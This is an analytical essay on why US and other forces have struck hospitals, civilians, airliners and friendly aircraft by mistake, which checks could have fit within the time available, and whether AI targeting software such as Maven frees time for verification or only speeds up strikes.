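On 3 October 2015, a US gunship was supporting Afghan troops and US special forces in Kunduz. The intended target was a building held by the Taliban, but the crew attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), about 400 metres away. The crew had looked at the hospital earlier, and it roughly matched the description of the target, according to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

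The hospital was on the no-strike list, and MSF had given US officials its correct coordinates. The crew had no ready access to the list during the attack and could not see a protective emblem on the building in the dark. The headquarters at Bagram had the list. The Washington Times (2015) reports that the crew sent Bagram its target's coordinates one minute before opening fire, but nobody there noticed that they matched a protected site.

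A computer can compare two sets of coordinates within a minute, but a busy officer probably can't notice the message, search the list and call the crew back in that time. The crew could have waited for a reply, although a firm rule to wait might lead to deaths if troops were under fire and the radio failed. A safer option would have been to load the list onto the aircraft before take-off and have software compare it with the actual aim point. This would add almost no delay and wouldn't depend on an answer from Bagram.

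The crew opened fire at about 2.08 am. At about 2.19, MSF staff began telling US officials that their hospital was under attack. The attack ended at about 2.38, so nearly two thirds of it took place after the first warning.

The delay arose partly because the officials who received the calls did not know who was firing. They passed messages through several levels of command before the special forces commander on the ground realised what the gunship was attacking. A gunship can stop between bursts, so a check was still useful after the first shot. That check needed a fast route to the crew, or a rule that nearby aircraft should cease fire as soon as a hospital reports an attack. A brief pause could endanger troops who depended on the gunship, but it would give the crew time to confirm its aim point. The law requires anyone who can stop an attack to do so once the mistake becomes clear, but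 this duty is of little use if the news takes 19 minutes to arrive.

CENTCOM found that human error, faulty procedures and equipment failures together caused the strike, and that US personnel responded inadequately to the calls for help. The investigation counted at least 30 deaths, and MSF later reported 42. Sixteen service members faced possible administrative or disciplinary action, and the penalties included reprimands and removal from command. The US commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of them had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but he did not call the attack a war crime, because it was unintentional.

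### Kabul, August 2021

In the Kabul case, US forces faced a real threat but suspected an innocent man. On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and many Afghans at the city's airport during the US evacuation. Three days later, US forces followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid organisation. A drone fired a missile at the parked car and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

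The Pentagon described the attack as a self-defence strike and admitted in September that it had been a mistake. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed it and blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law of war.

Video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the strike, but Said thought this was easy to miss unless someone was looking for it. The staff had made a more basic error hours earlier, when they began to suspect the car and interpret ordinary errands as preparations for a bombing. A New York Times investigation found that containers loaded into the car had held water.

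Eight hours is long enough for someone to list the innocent explanations for each stop and ask what evidence would rule them out, even though many planned strikes allow weeks and another bombing at the crowded airport could have killed many people. Said recommended giving this kind of role in future strike cells to a "red team", whose job would be to challenge the prevailing view.

### Are hurried strikes more dangerous?

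According to the reviews of US airstrikes that Huntley surveys, mistakes leading to civilian deaths are more likely in dynamic and self-defence strikes than in deliberate ones. The reviews include an independent assessment that Congress ordered and the research organisation RAND published in 2022. They attribute civilian deaths to missing or wrong information and unfamiliarity with local customs, made worse by confirmation bias. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 review recommended better tools to help ground force commanders understand what is happening around them.

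Huntley gives no casualty rates, and totals alone would be misleading. Suppose that 90 of every 100 strikes are dynamic and the rest are planned, and that 10 per cent of each kind kill civilians. Dynamic strikes would then make up nine of every ten strikes that killed civilians, even though neither kind was riskier. A fair comparison needs the number of strikes of each kind. It should also account for location, because dynamic strikes often hit fighters moving among civilians in towns, and such strikes might be dangerous even if staff had more time.

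The casualty counts are also unreliable. All the reviews that Huntley discusses found fault with how the US military investigated and reported civilian deaths. If the military overlooks more deaths from one kind of strike than from the other, the comparison will be wrong.

Recent cuts have probably made this harder to study. According to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had stopped funding its platform for tracking civilian harm and had lost or reassigned many of the staff who worked on the problem. By the end of the 2025 financial year, the department had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives in its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm.

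In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who oversaw US operations in Iran, told senators that he knew of only one incident of civilian casualties, the attack on the Minab school, in more than 13,600 strikes. The monitoring group Airwars had recorded more than 300 incidents since the war began. Some of Airwars' reports may be wrong or concern Israeli strikes, but the gap is too large for anyone to calculate a reliable rate for either kind of strike from the public figures.

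### Waiting for a better moment

Waiting works best when it will give someone a clearer view of the target. The ground force commander in Uruzgan originally meant to let the vehicles approach. Benton's deputy at Bagram, who had served in the same area, supported this plan and said he had never let his teams call in close air support against a target they could not see themselves.

The danger of waiting depends on what the target can do in the meantime. The commander in Kandahar feared that the convoy might reach a residential compound, where US rules made strikes more difficult. If the passengers had been fighters, letting them come closer would have given them a chance to shoot first. Troops already under accurate fire may be unable to wait even two minutes. Aircraft also run low on fuel during a delay, as the gunship did.

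More observation helps little unless someone decides what to look for. The drone crew could have asked what they would expect to see if the passengers were ordinary travellers. Children, a stop for prayer and a turn away from the soldiers would all have been consistent with that. Writing these signs down beforehand would have made it harder for the crew to treat each one as further evidence of guilt, although none of them proves innocence.

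### A second reviewer told to argue against the strike

Assigning a sceptic makes disagreement part of someone's job, so it does not depend on a junior analyst having the courage to object. The sceptic can work while others choose a weapon and estimate the damage, so the check may add no time. The main drawback is that every shift needs another trained person.

In Uruzgan the screeners partly filled this role without being assigned it. They doubted the flanking theory and said so within minutes, but their messages went to the drone crew they disagreed with. A sceptic therefore needs to be able to speak directly to the person approving the strike, who should have to answer the objection before giving clearance. Access to other evidence, such as maps or local informants, would also help if the sceptic sees only the same blurred video as everyone else.

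False alarms are a serious drawback. Suppose that 5 of every 100 proposed strikes are aimed at civilians, and that the sceptic objects to 90 per cent of those and to 20 per cent of the sound ones. The sceptic then makes 4.5 correct objections and 19 mistaken ones, so only about one objection in five is correct. Commanders may learn to ignore the sceptic. Yet if each objection takes two minutes and the target is a car under steady surveillance, 19 short delays could be acceptable for the sake of stopping four or five wrongful strikes. They would be much harder to justify if each delay left a patrol under fire.

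The sceptic reviewing a strike should be able to require a brief check of a specific point, but not to block the strike indefinitely. When the strike is in self-defence, the sceptic might get to ask only one question, such as whether the people in the target area are the ones shooting.

### Calling the lawyer

A lawyer can help even in a dynamic strike. Cowan arrived in Kandahar soon after 8 am, knowing little about the operation, and still advised against the strike before the helicopters attacked. If someone had woken him with a call at 5.45, when the ground force commander asked for more aircraft, he would have had more than two hours before the attack, and the call would not have delayed the operation.

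The request for aircraft would therefore be a good point for staff to call the lawyer. The lawyer would then be involved while the aircraft were on their way, whether or not anyone had declared an emergency. But the lawyer also needs contact with whoever holds approval authority, because advice to a headquarters that has delegated the decision may not affect the strike.

A call to a lawyer is less useful when the error is purely factual. A lawyer in Kunduz who believed that the gunship was aiming at the Taliban building might have found nothing wrong with the target. The lawyer could have asked whether anyone had checked the coordinates against the no-strike list, but an operations officer or a computer could also have run that check. If troops are under fire, the lawyer should listen and interrupt only if something looks wrong, so that nobody has to wait for a formal opinion.

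### Diverting a weapon in flight

The last chance to call off a strike comes after launch, if someone can still steer or disable the weapon. The Predator over Uruzgan carried a Hellfire missile, which flies towards a spot marked by a laser. In principle, the operator can lead the missile away by moving the spot. The pilot who spared a church in 1999 did this with a guided bomb. Unguided rockets and cannon shells cannot be redirected once fired, although the crew can stop firing more.

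Diversion suits a late change that is easy to see, such as a child running towards a parked car. Suppose a missile flies for 30 seconds and the child appears after 15. If the crew needs five seconds to notice and react, they have ten left to steer the missile away. If the child appears with only four seconds left, the missile will hit before they can react. The crew can save time by choosing an empty place to divert the missile to before firing, and by agreeing that anyone who sees a civilian may call for the diversion without asking permission.

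A diverted missile still explodes, so it needs open ground within reach, which a crowded city may not have. It also warns the people in the target area, and any real attackers among them may then escape or open fire. For troops about to be overrun, losing that one shot could be fatal.

Diversion also could not have corrected the original mistakes in these three cases, because the crews already believed that the convoy, the hospital and the car were lawful targets and had no reason to steer a weapon away from them. Diversion might have saved lives in Kabul if someone had noticed the child in time, but the crew would still have been looking for another chance to hit Ahmadi's car.

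## What can be checked in air and missile defence?

Air defenders can't choose when an engagement begins. A missile flying just above the sea may hit them less than two minutes after they first detect it. Few checks can be done in that time unless a machine does them or someone has finished them beforehand. But when air defenders have shot down airliners or friendly aircraft, the crew often had more time than they thought.

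### How long a missile is in view

The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until the missile comes over the horizon. An observer at height h can see a distance of √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, so engineers use a radius a third larger than the real one, about 8,500 kilometres. With h in metres, the horizon is then 4.12 × √h kilometres away. The missile's height extends the range in the same way, so the two distances are added. For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile at five metres:

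4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 km

A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 850 metres a second, it takes about 32.

The crew can't spend all of that time on checks. Suppose the system needs ten seconds to track the missile and prepare a launch, the interceptor averages 900 metres a second, and the crew wants to hit the missile at least four kilometres from the ship. The crew then has about 64 seconds for checks against the slower missile and 13 against the faster one. If the crew also wants time for a second shot, and needs five seconds to see that the first has missed and fire again, it has 52 seconds for checks against the slower missile. It has no time for a second shot at the faster one, even with no checks.

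Doubling the radar's height to 40 metres with a taller mast adds only about 25 seconds of warning against the slower missile and nine against the faster. A radar on an aircraft 8,000 metres up could in principle detect the slower missile 21 minutes before it arrived, if the radar was powerful enough and the data link to the ship worked.

Other threats allow more time:

| Threat | Distance when first seen | Speed | Time until it arrives |
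|---|---|---|---|
| Fast missile at 5 metres | 28 km | 850 m/s | 32 seconds |
| Slower missile at 5 metres | 28 km | 300 m/s | 92 seconds |
| Aircraft soon after take-off | 87 km | 200 m/s | About 7 minutes |
| Slow drone at 100 metres | 60 km | 50 m/s | About 20 minutes |

Ballistic missiles fly high enough for radar to detect them from much further away, and they usually give the crew minutes to respond too. The time a crew thinks it has therefore depends on what it thinks the target is. If it mistakes an aircraft for a missile, it will also think it has to fire sooner.

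### The checks that exist

The quickest check is identification friend or foe (IFF). The defender's equipment sends a signal and the aircraft's transponder automatically replies with a code. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be switched off or either side's equipment may be faulty. Airliners reply with a civilian code, which an attacker can imitate.

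Defenders can also check whether an aircraft is in an agreed flight corridor. This takes seconds if the corridor is already on the display, but it may reveal little. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), air corridors covered more than half of the Persian Gulf, and an attacker might use one as a disguise.

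The radar data already includes speed and height, though the crew needs several readings to tell whether an aircraft is climbing or diving. The crew may not be able to tell an airliner from a fighter by speed alone. US forces had seen Iranian F-14 fighters patrolling at 350 to 400 knots, and the airliner in the 1988 case was flying at about 380 knots.

A radio warning takes longer because the pilot must be listening on the right frequency, realise that the message is meant for that aircraft, and respond. If the incoming object is a missile, it can't answer.

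The crew can also ask a higher headquarters, which helps if headquarters has information the crew lacks, such as a list of friendly flights. If headquarters knows only what the crew has reported, it may repeat the crew's mistake with more authority.

A commander sets the weapons control status before the engagement, so it takes up no time during it. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. A commander can set different statuses for different kinds of target, such as "free" for ballistic missiles and "tight" for aircraft.

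The weapons control status offers less protection when the crew misidentifies the target. Under "tight", a crew may not shoot at an unknown aircraft, but it may shoot at one it wrongly identifies as a hostile missile. The self-defence exception applies under every status, so a crew that believes a missile is coming straight at it can fire even under "hold".

"Hold fire" is a separate emergency order for a crew to stop shooting and, if possible, to keep missiles already in flight from reaching their target.

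### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by airlines and Iran's air force. The ship shot down the Airbus, killing about 290 people. The Department of Defense reconstructed the sequence of events from the ship's data tapes.

| Time after detection | Event |
|---|---|
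| 0 | The ship's radar detects the aircraft 87 km away |
| About 2–3 min | The ship begins radio warnings, first on the military distress frequency and then on the international one |
| About 3 min | The crew hears a report that the aircraft is an F-14 |
| About 4 min | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away; headquarters agrees but orders a warning first |
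| About 5 min | The aircraft reaches 37 km; the captain, Will Rogers, does not fire |
| About 6 min | Another US ship, USS Sides, sends the last warning |
| 7 min 5 s | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 7 min 22 s | Two missiles leave the ship |
| 7 min 43 s | The missiles hit the aircraft about 15 km away |

Rogers learned of the possible threat about four minutes before deciding to fire. General George Crist, who led Central Command, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision.

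The crew tried nearly every check available. The IFF equipment briefly picked up a military code associated with Iranian F-14s. The signal may have come from a military plane on the ground, because the operator had aimed the equipment at the airfield and had to move its range setting by hand to follow the airliner. The code never appeared again, and the ship's main radar system recorded only the airliner's civilian code.

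The airliner was inside its corridor, but five or six kilometres from the centre line, which Rogers thought unusual for a commercial flight. It had also taken off 27 minutes late. One officer suggested that it might be an airliner, but nobody else in the control room questioned its identification as an F-14.

The ship sent five warnings on the military frequency and four on the international distress frequency, and got no reply. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, blamed the airliner's crew for not monitoring the international frequency. The investigators did not have the airliner's flight recorders, so they could not check what the pilots had heard.

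Headquarters answered in time, but it had been told that the aircraft was an F-14, so its agreement did not confirm the identification. Rogers then let the aircraft come closer than the range at which he had permission to fire, partly because he had detected no radar signals from it. This gave the crew roughly two more minutes, which they used to send more warnings rather than re-examine the identification.

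The most useful check would have been a glance at the console in front of Rogers's air-defence adviser, which would have taken a few seconds. As the aircraft approached, a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending and gaining speed, but the console would have shown that it was climbing. The adviser passed the report on without looking at the console. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told investigators. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relying on his adviser, and the ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time.

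Crist thought the false report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft could still have attacked from its actual height and the crew would have gone on treating it as possibly hostile. His objection is reasonable, since a correct altitude report would not have proved the aircraft was an airliner. But a correct report would have removed one of the main reasons for thinking an attack had begun.

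Waiting was dangerous if the aircraft was a fighter. It was getting about six kilometres closer every half-minute. Iran had Maverick missiles that could be fired from up to 24 kilometres away, so an attacker carrying them could already have fired when Rogers turned the key. An F-14 with ordinary bombs would have had to come much closer. The inquiry found no record of Iranian F-14s attacking with bombs, although they could be modified to do so.

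A second crew tracking the same aircraft did not necessarily provide an independent check. *The Fog of War*, by the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, reports that the crew of USS Sides also tracked the flight, were told that it was an F-14 and radioed warnings. *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges*, a Norsk Luftvern blog article that cites no sources, adds that the captain of Sides had recognised the airliner but assumed that the crew of Vincennes knew better. If so, a short message between the two ships might have raised doubts.

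The first official account was also badly wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe said the aircraft was diving at over 500 miles an hour outside the normal corridor, but investigators found that it was flying more slowly, climbing, and inside the corridor.

### Aircraft mistaken for missiles

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, ground-based US Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 22 March (Norsk Luftvern's date), a battery in Kuwait destroyed a returning British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The battery's system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars.

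The crew checked for an IFF signal but got no adequate reply. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, and the jet was outside its designated safe corridor. Norsk Luftvern lists other causes that the British investigation identified, including overly broad criteria for classifying threats and a firing doctrine that put speed ahead of verification. The crew's training had focused on ballistic missiles.

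The British board of inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute. It thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. So a delay could have saved the aircraft even if nobody answered a query. But the crew believed a missile was coming at them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them.

On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing the pilot, Nathan White. Norsk Luftvern says one battery mistook the jet for a ballistic missile and a second battery reached the same conclusion, which made the command centre more confident. Two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Checking a list of friendly flights would have been a better test because the result would not have depended on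 how the radar classified the target.

Mislabelling the returning jet as a ballistic missile also made the crews appear to have a deadline, although the jet posed no threat. Norsk Luftvern estimates that a Patriot crew may have fewer than ten seconds to engage a ballistic missile. It is unclear how long the crews near Karbala actually had.

On 8 January 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 soon after take-off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it had left the airport open.

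Iran's accident investigators reported that the unit had not realigned its equipment after moving. The direction on its display was wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner leaving Tehran appeared to be approaching the city. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not reach the coordination centre. Less than a minute later, having received no answer, the operator fired without the permission the procedure required.

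Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who then commanded the Guard's aerospace force, said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. The operator faced that deadline because of the misidentification. A strict rule to hold fire until someone answered would have spared the airliner, but it would also have let a real cruise missile through, which is why choosing a default, discussed later, is difficult.

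### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the US cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from missiles and drones launched by the Houthis in Yemen. Early on 22 December local time, the cruiser fired two missiles at two of the carrier's own F/A-18 jets. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the first missile hit one jet after both crew members had ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

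The two jets were coming in to land. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the ship's crew had mistaken the first for an anti-ship missile. Several checks that should have prevented this were not working properly:

- The ship's IFF system had failed repeatedly, and the crew on duty did not know that it was faulty.
- Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening.
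- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- The radar on an airborne early-warning plane overhead also had problems.

The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the system had marked the two jets as "unknown". A missing IFF reply would have been some evidence that a target was hostile if the IFF system had been working, but it was broken, so a missing reply was almost no evidence at all.

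The published accounts do not make clear how long the captain had to decide. If the targets had been slow missiles first seen at the horizon, the captain would have had at most about a minute and a half to decide on each. But the jets had been in the air for some time and were returning to a carrier in the same group. Calling the carrier to ask which aircraft were still out would probably have exposed the mistake, particularly if someone had called before the alarm.

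Another screen already showed the correct information. At 11.25 pm GMT, the minute the shooting began, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire.

Five minutes was far too long. The ship fired its second missile about a minute after the first, so a hold-fire order would have had to reach the crew within that minute to stop it. TWZ also reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so a faster order might have failed too.

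Navy investigators mostly blamed the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes their finding that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" on the information available. They also found that the crew relied too much on the ship's technology and failed to notice warning signs or voice concerns. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that nobody challenged the captain firmly enough.

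The captain had raised his own concern, calling his superiors when the strike group surprised him by reassigning attack jets to defend against incoming drones and missiles. Nobody responded by agreeing on a list of which jets would return and when.

### Three jets over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. Jennings (2026), in *Update*, noted that neither government had said which Kuwaiti unit fired.

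Many people took the statement to mean ground-based missiles. Norsk Luftvern based much of its explanation on that assumption, describing operators overwhelmed by targets. Later reports suggested a different cause. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* summarises accounts from unnamed sources that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

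In June, Iranian state television interviewed three men who said they had flown two F-5 fighters below 15 metres to bomb a US base in Kuwait. They claimed that the raid had so confused the Kuwaitis that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15Es. In *Iran conflict 2026*, Binnie (2026) describes the report that a single Kuwaiti fighter shot them down as uncorroborated. The interview doesn't corroborate it, since the men could have taken the detail from press reports published in March.

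*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) mentions image analysis suggesting that a missile from a Kuwaiti F/A-18 hit at least one of the jets. The evidence therefore suggests that a fighter was responsible, but no official finding on the cause appears to be public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three losses as friendly fire but does not explain how the misidentification happened.

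If a fighter did fire, its pilot may have been able to make checks that a missile battery's crew could not. The shootdown happened at 7.03 am local time, after sunrise, and a pilot chasing a slow drone can usually fly close enough to look at it. But approaching an enemy fighter is dangerous, and if the pilot had been warned of Iranian jets, firing from a distance would have seemed safer. Until investigators publish what the pilot knew and when, outsiders can't tell whether the pilot had seconds or minutes to decide.

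Similar mistakes are still happening. On 4 December 2026 the pilot of a US F-16 ejected over the Strait of Hormuz because of what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that the assessment is preliminary and that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet.

### Was there really no time?

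In most of these cases, the crew's deadline came from a mistaken identification. The table shows how much time the crew had and which check might have revealed the mistake.

| Case | Time available | Check that might have helped | Would it have fitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | About 7 minutes, with less than 1 for the final decision | Read the altitude on a console | Yes |
| British Tornado | About 1 minute | Wait for the flight path to change | Probably |
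| US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala | Unclear | Compare the track with friendly flights | Unclear |
| Flight 752 | Less than 1 minute after the attempted report | Hold fire until the coordination centre replied | Yes, though the wait might have been long |
| USS Gettysburg | Unclear | Ask the carrier which jets were still out | Probably, if asked before the alarm |
| F-15Es over Kuwait | Not published | Look at the aircraft, or ask a controller | Unclear |

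These crews did not necessarily have all the time they needed. A crew has to plan for the threat it thinks it faces, and if an unknown object is a missile, the ship may be sunk while the crew waits for certainty. Crowe made this argument about Rogers, who he thought could not both protect the ship and resolve every ambiguity.

Time pressure is a stronger reason to skip long checks than short ones. It does not excuse skipping a check that takes a few seconds, such as reading an altitude, when the crew has already spent minutes sending warnings. It also doesn't excuse skipping checks that someone could have finished before the target appeared.

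Holding fire briefly was often more promising than asking for information. A query needs a working link and someone at the other end who knows more. The crew of the Vincennes got an answer that repeated their own mistake, and the operator in Tehran got no answer. A short hold needs neither a link nor a better-informed contact, because the crew may be able to identify the aircraft if it turns, climbs or flies past, but a real attacker would get closer during the hold.

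The earlier formula for the value of delay applies here. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an unknown aircraft is an airliner with 290 people on board, and a ten-second check would reveal this half the time. The check then saves 14.5 lives on average. Suppose also that if the aircraft is hostile, the delay raises the chance of a hit on the ship by 5 percentage points, and that a hit would kill 100 sailors. The delay then causes 0.9 × 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, deaths on average, so the check is worthwhile. If the delay raised the chance of a hit by 20 points, it would cause 18 deaths on average, and firing at once would be better. The break-even point is an increase of about 16 points. A crew can't do this sum during an attack, but the people who write its procedures can do it beforehand for different kinds of target.

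### The ship that did not fire

The danger of waiting became clear on 17 May 1987, when an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Two Exocet missiles killed 37 sailors, and the ship never fired a weapon.

Norsk Luftvern says that USS Stark's fire-control radar was on standby and its close-in gun had not been activated. A US surveillance plane had labelled the Iraqi aircraft friendly. An Exocet flies at about 300 metres a second, so a ship that first notices one at the horizon has around a minute and a half. Switching on weapons and deciding whether to use them can take up much of that time. Stark's crew therefore needed to question the "friendly" label and get the ship's defences ready before the launch, while the aircraft was still approaching.

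After the attack on Stark, the United States revised its rules of engagement to make clear that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Vincennes shot down the airliner less than 14 months later. The new rules and the memory of Stark made firing on an uncertain target easier to justify, though the rules did not cause the false report about the airliner's altitude.

The starting assumption had also shifted towards treating aircraft as hostile. Crist found that directives in the US naval command in the region labelled every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and ordered a correction. Under that label, an airliner taking off from Bandar Abbas would be presumed hostile unless it was identified as civilian within minutes. The opposite label, which presumed aircraft to be friendly, had left Stark unprepared. A label based on an aircraft's origin or nationality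 can be a reasonable first guess, but it should prompt further checks while there is time.

### Checks to finish before the alarm

The most practical improvements can be made hours or weeks before an engagement. Gettysburg's crew could have tested the IFF system and reported the faults to everyone who relied on it. The strike group could have circulated an approved air-defence plan to all its units and given the cruiser a current list of returning jets. The crews also needed more practice together, since Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

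The Navy later found the IFF problem on other ships. TWZ reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis, the combat system that links a ship's radar to its weapons, and has started 15 training initiatives. Better equipment should reduce false alarms, but crews also need to know when it has failed. A sensible rule would tighten the weapons control status for aircraft whenever IFF is unreliable, while leaving crews free to fire at confirmed missiles. This would not have saved the first jet, because the crew was convinced it was a missile, so the rule would also have to specify what counts as confirmation when IFF is down.

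Displays can also save seconds. After the Iran Air shootdown, Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and that the air-defence officers confirm any important report that arrived just before the captain had to decide. Both changes would make altitude easier to check in the last minute, when the captain is busy and an adviser may be repeating an unverified report.

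## Does AI give people more time to check, and do they use it?

A better display can save a ship's crew a few seconds, while software that finds and prepares targets can save headquarters staff hours that they could spend on verification. Whether they use the time that way depends mainly on how many targets the commander wants. In the Iran war, US forces have used AI to strike targets faster than ever before, but nobody has published how long anyone spent checking each one.

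### Which steps does software shorten?

AI decision-support systems do two different jobs. Some process intelligence, for example by recognising vehicles in drone video or translating and summarising intercepted calls. Others nominate targets by ranking people or buildings as candidates for attack. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) discuss the two jobs separately in *Stop Saying "AI"*, and they worry more about nomination because it lets people hand over the choice of whom to kill.

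RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists tasks that AI tools assist with in Maven, the US system used in the Iran war. These tasks include tracking people and objects, matching weapons to targets and estimating collateral damage. The table shows what software can speed up at each step and what work remains.

| Step | What software can do quickly | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Search imagery | Mark vehicles, buildings and changes | Getting a drone or satellite to take new pictures |
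| Match databases | Compare names and coordinates across many lists | Finding out which record is right when two disagree |
| Draft the target file | Collect the evidence and write a first version | Reading it and testing its weak points |
| Pair a weapon with the target | Rank the weapons within reach | Moving the weapon into position |
| Estimate collateral damage | Calculate the danger area and likely casualties | Learning who is actually there |
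| Judge proportionality | Supply some of the facts | Deciding whether the expected harm would be excessive |
| Answer for the decision | Keep a record of it | Understanding the case well enough to defend it |

The speed of checking often depends on how quickly staff can get new evidence. RUSI's August 2026 paper on European targeting explains that radio and radar sensors can detect hundreds of possible targets, but that staff will often need a drone or satellite to confirm what those targets are. An enemy can also send false signals. If software finds 60 possible targets an hour and the available drones can confirm 20, the queue grows by 40 an hour, and faster software would make it grow more quickly.

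Software cannot calculate whether a strike is proportionate, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage also depends on the commander's plan. A quick estimate may still be mistaken for a legal judgment. Suppose a program shows a forecast of four civilian deaths in green because a colonel has the authority to approve any strike with a forecast below ten. The strike could still be unlawful, and probably would be if the target were a single empty lorry.

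A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility rests with the human operator and the chain of command, Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open.

### What does the US military claim for Maven?

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems. Maven lets them do the same work in one.

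The best-known figure comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) for this comparison, and also reports that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. That factor is probably the staffing ratio (2,000 to 20) rather than a separate measurement of speed.

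The comparison is impressive but rough. The two staffs worked on different targets, one in an exercise and the other in a war, and communications had improved in the two decades between them. Kahn and colleagues give no error rate for either staff, so the figure can't show whether the smaller one made fewer mistakes.

A smaller staff also has fewer people who might notice something by chance. In Belgrade, an intelligence officer doubted the target, and near USS Gettysburg, a lawyer saw friendly symbols on a supposed missile. Neither was responsible for approving the attack. A command that uses software to do without most of its staff may need to assign some of those who remain to look for errors.

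In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools could cut work that used to take hours or even days to seconds. US forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets in Iran. DefenseScoop quotes him as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and Hegseth has made the same point to senators.

These statements are about who decides, but a person can make a final decision after an hour's study or a glance. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran operations, or one every 86 seconds. If ten commanders had shared the approvals and worked around the clock, each could have spent about 14 minutes on a target. Commanders had probably approved many of the targets earlier, when they could have taken much longer. *AI military targeting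 may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

### More checking or more strikes?

Supporters of AI targeting expect it to make strikes more accurate. Software can examine far more data about each target, which in theory makes identification more certain and estimates of civilian harm more reliable. It can also flag an old photograph or a missing approval immediately, and it leaves staff more time for work that needs human attention.

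Critics expect commanders to use the time AI saves to process more targets. Legal and ethical review would then become the slow step, and reviewers would come under pressure to hurry.

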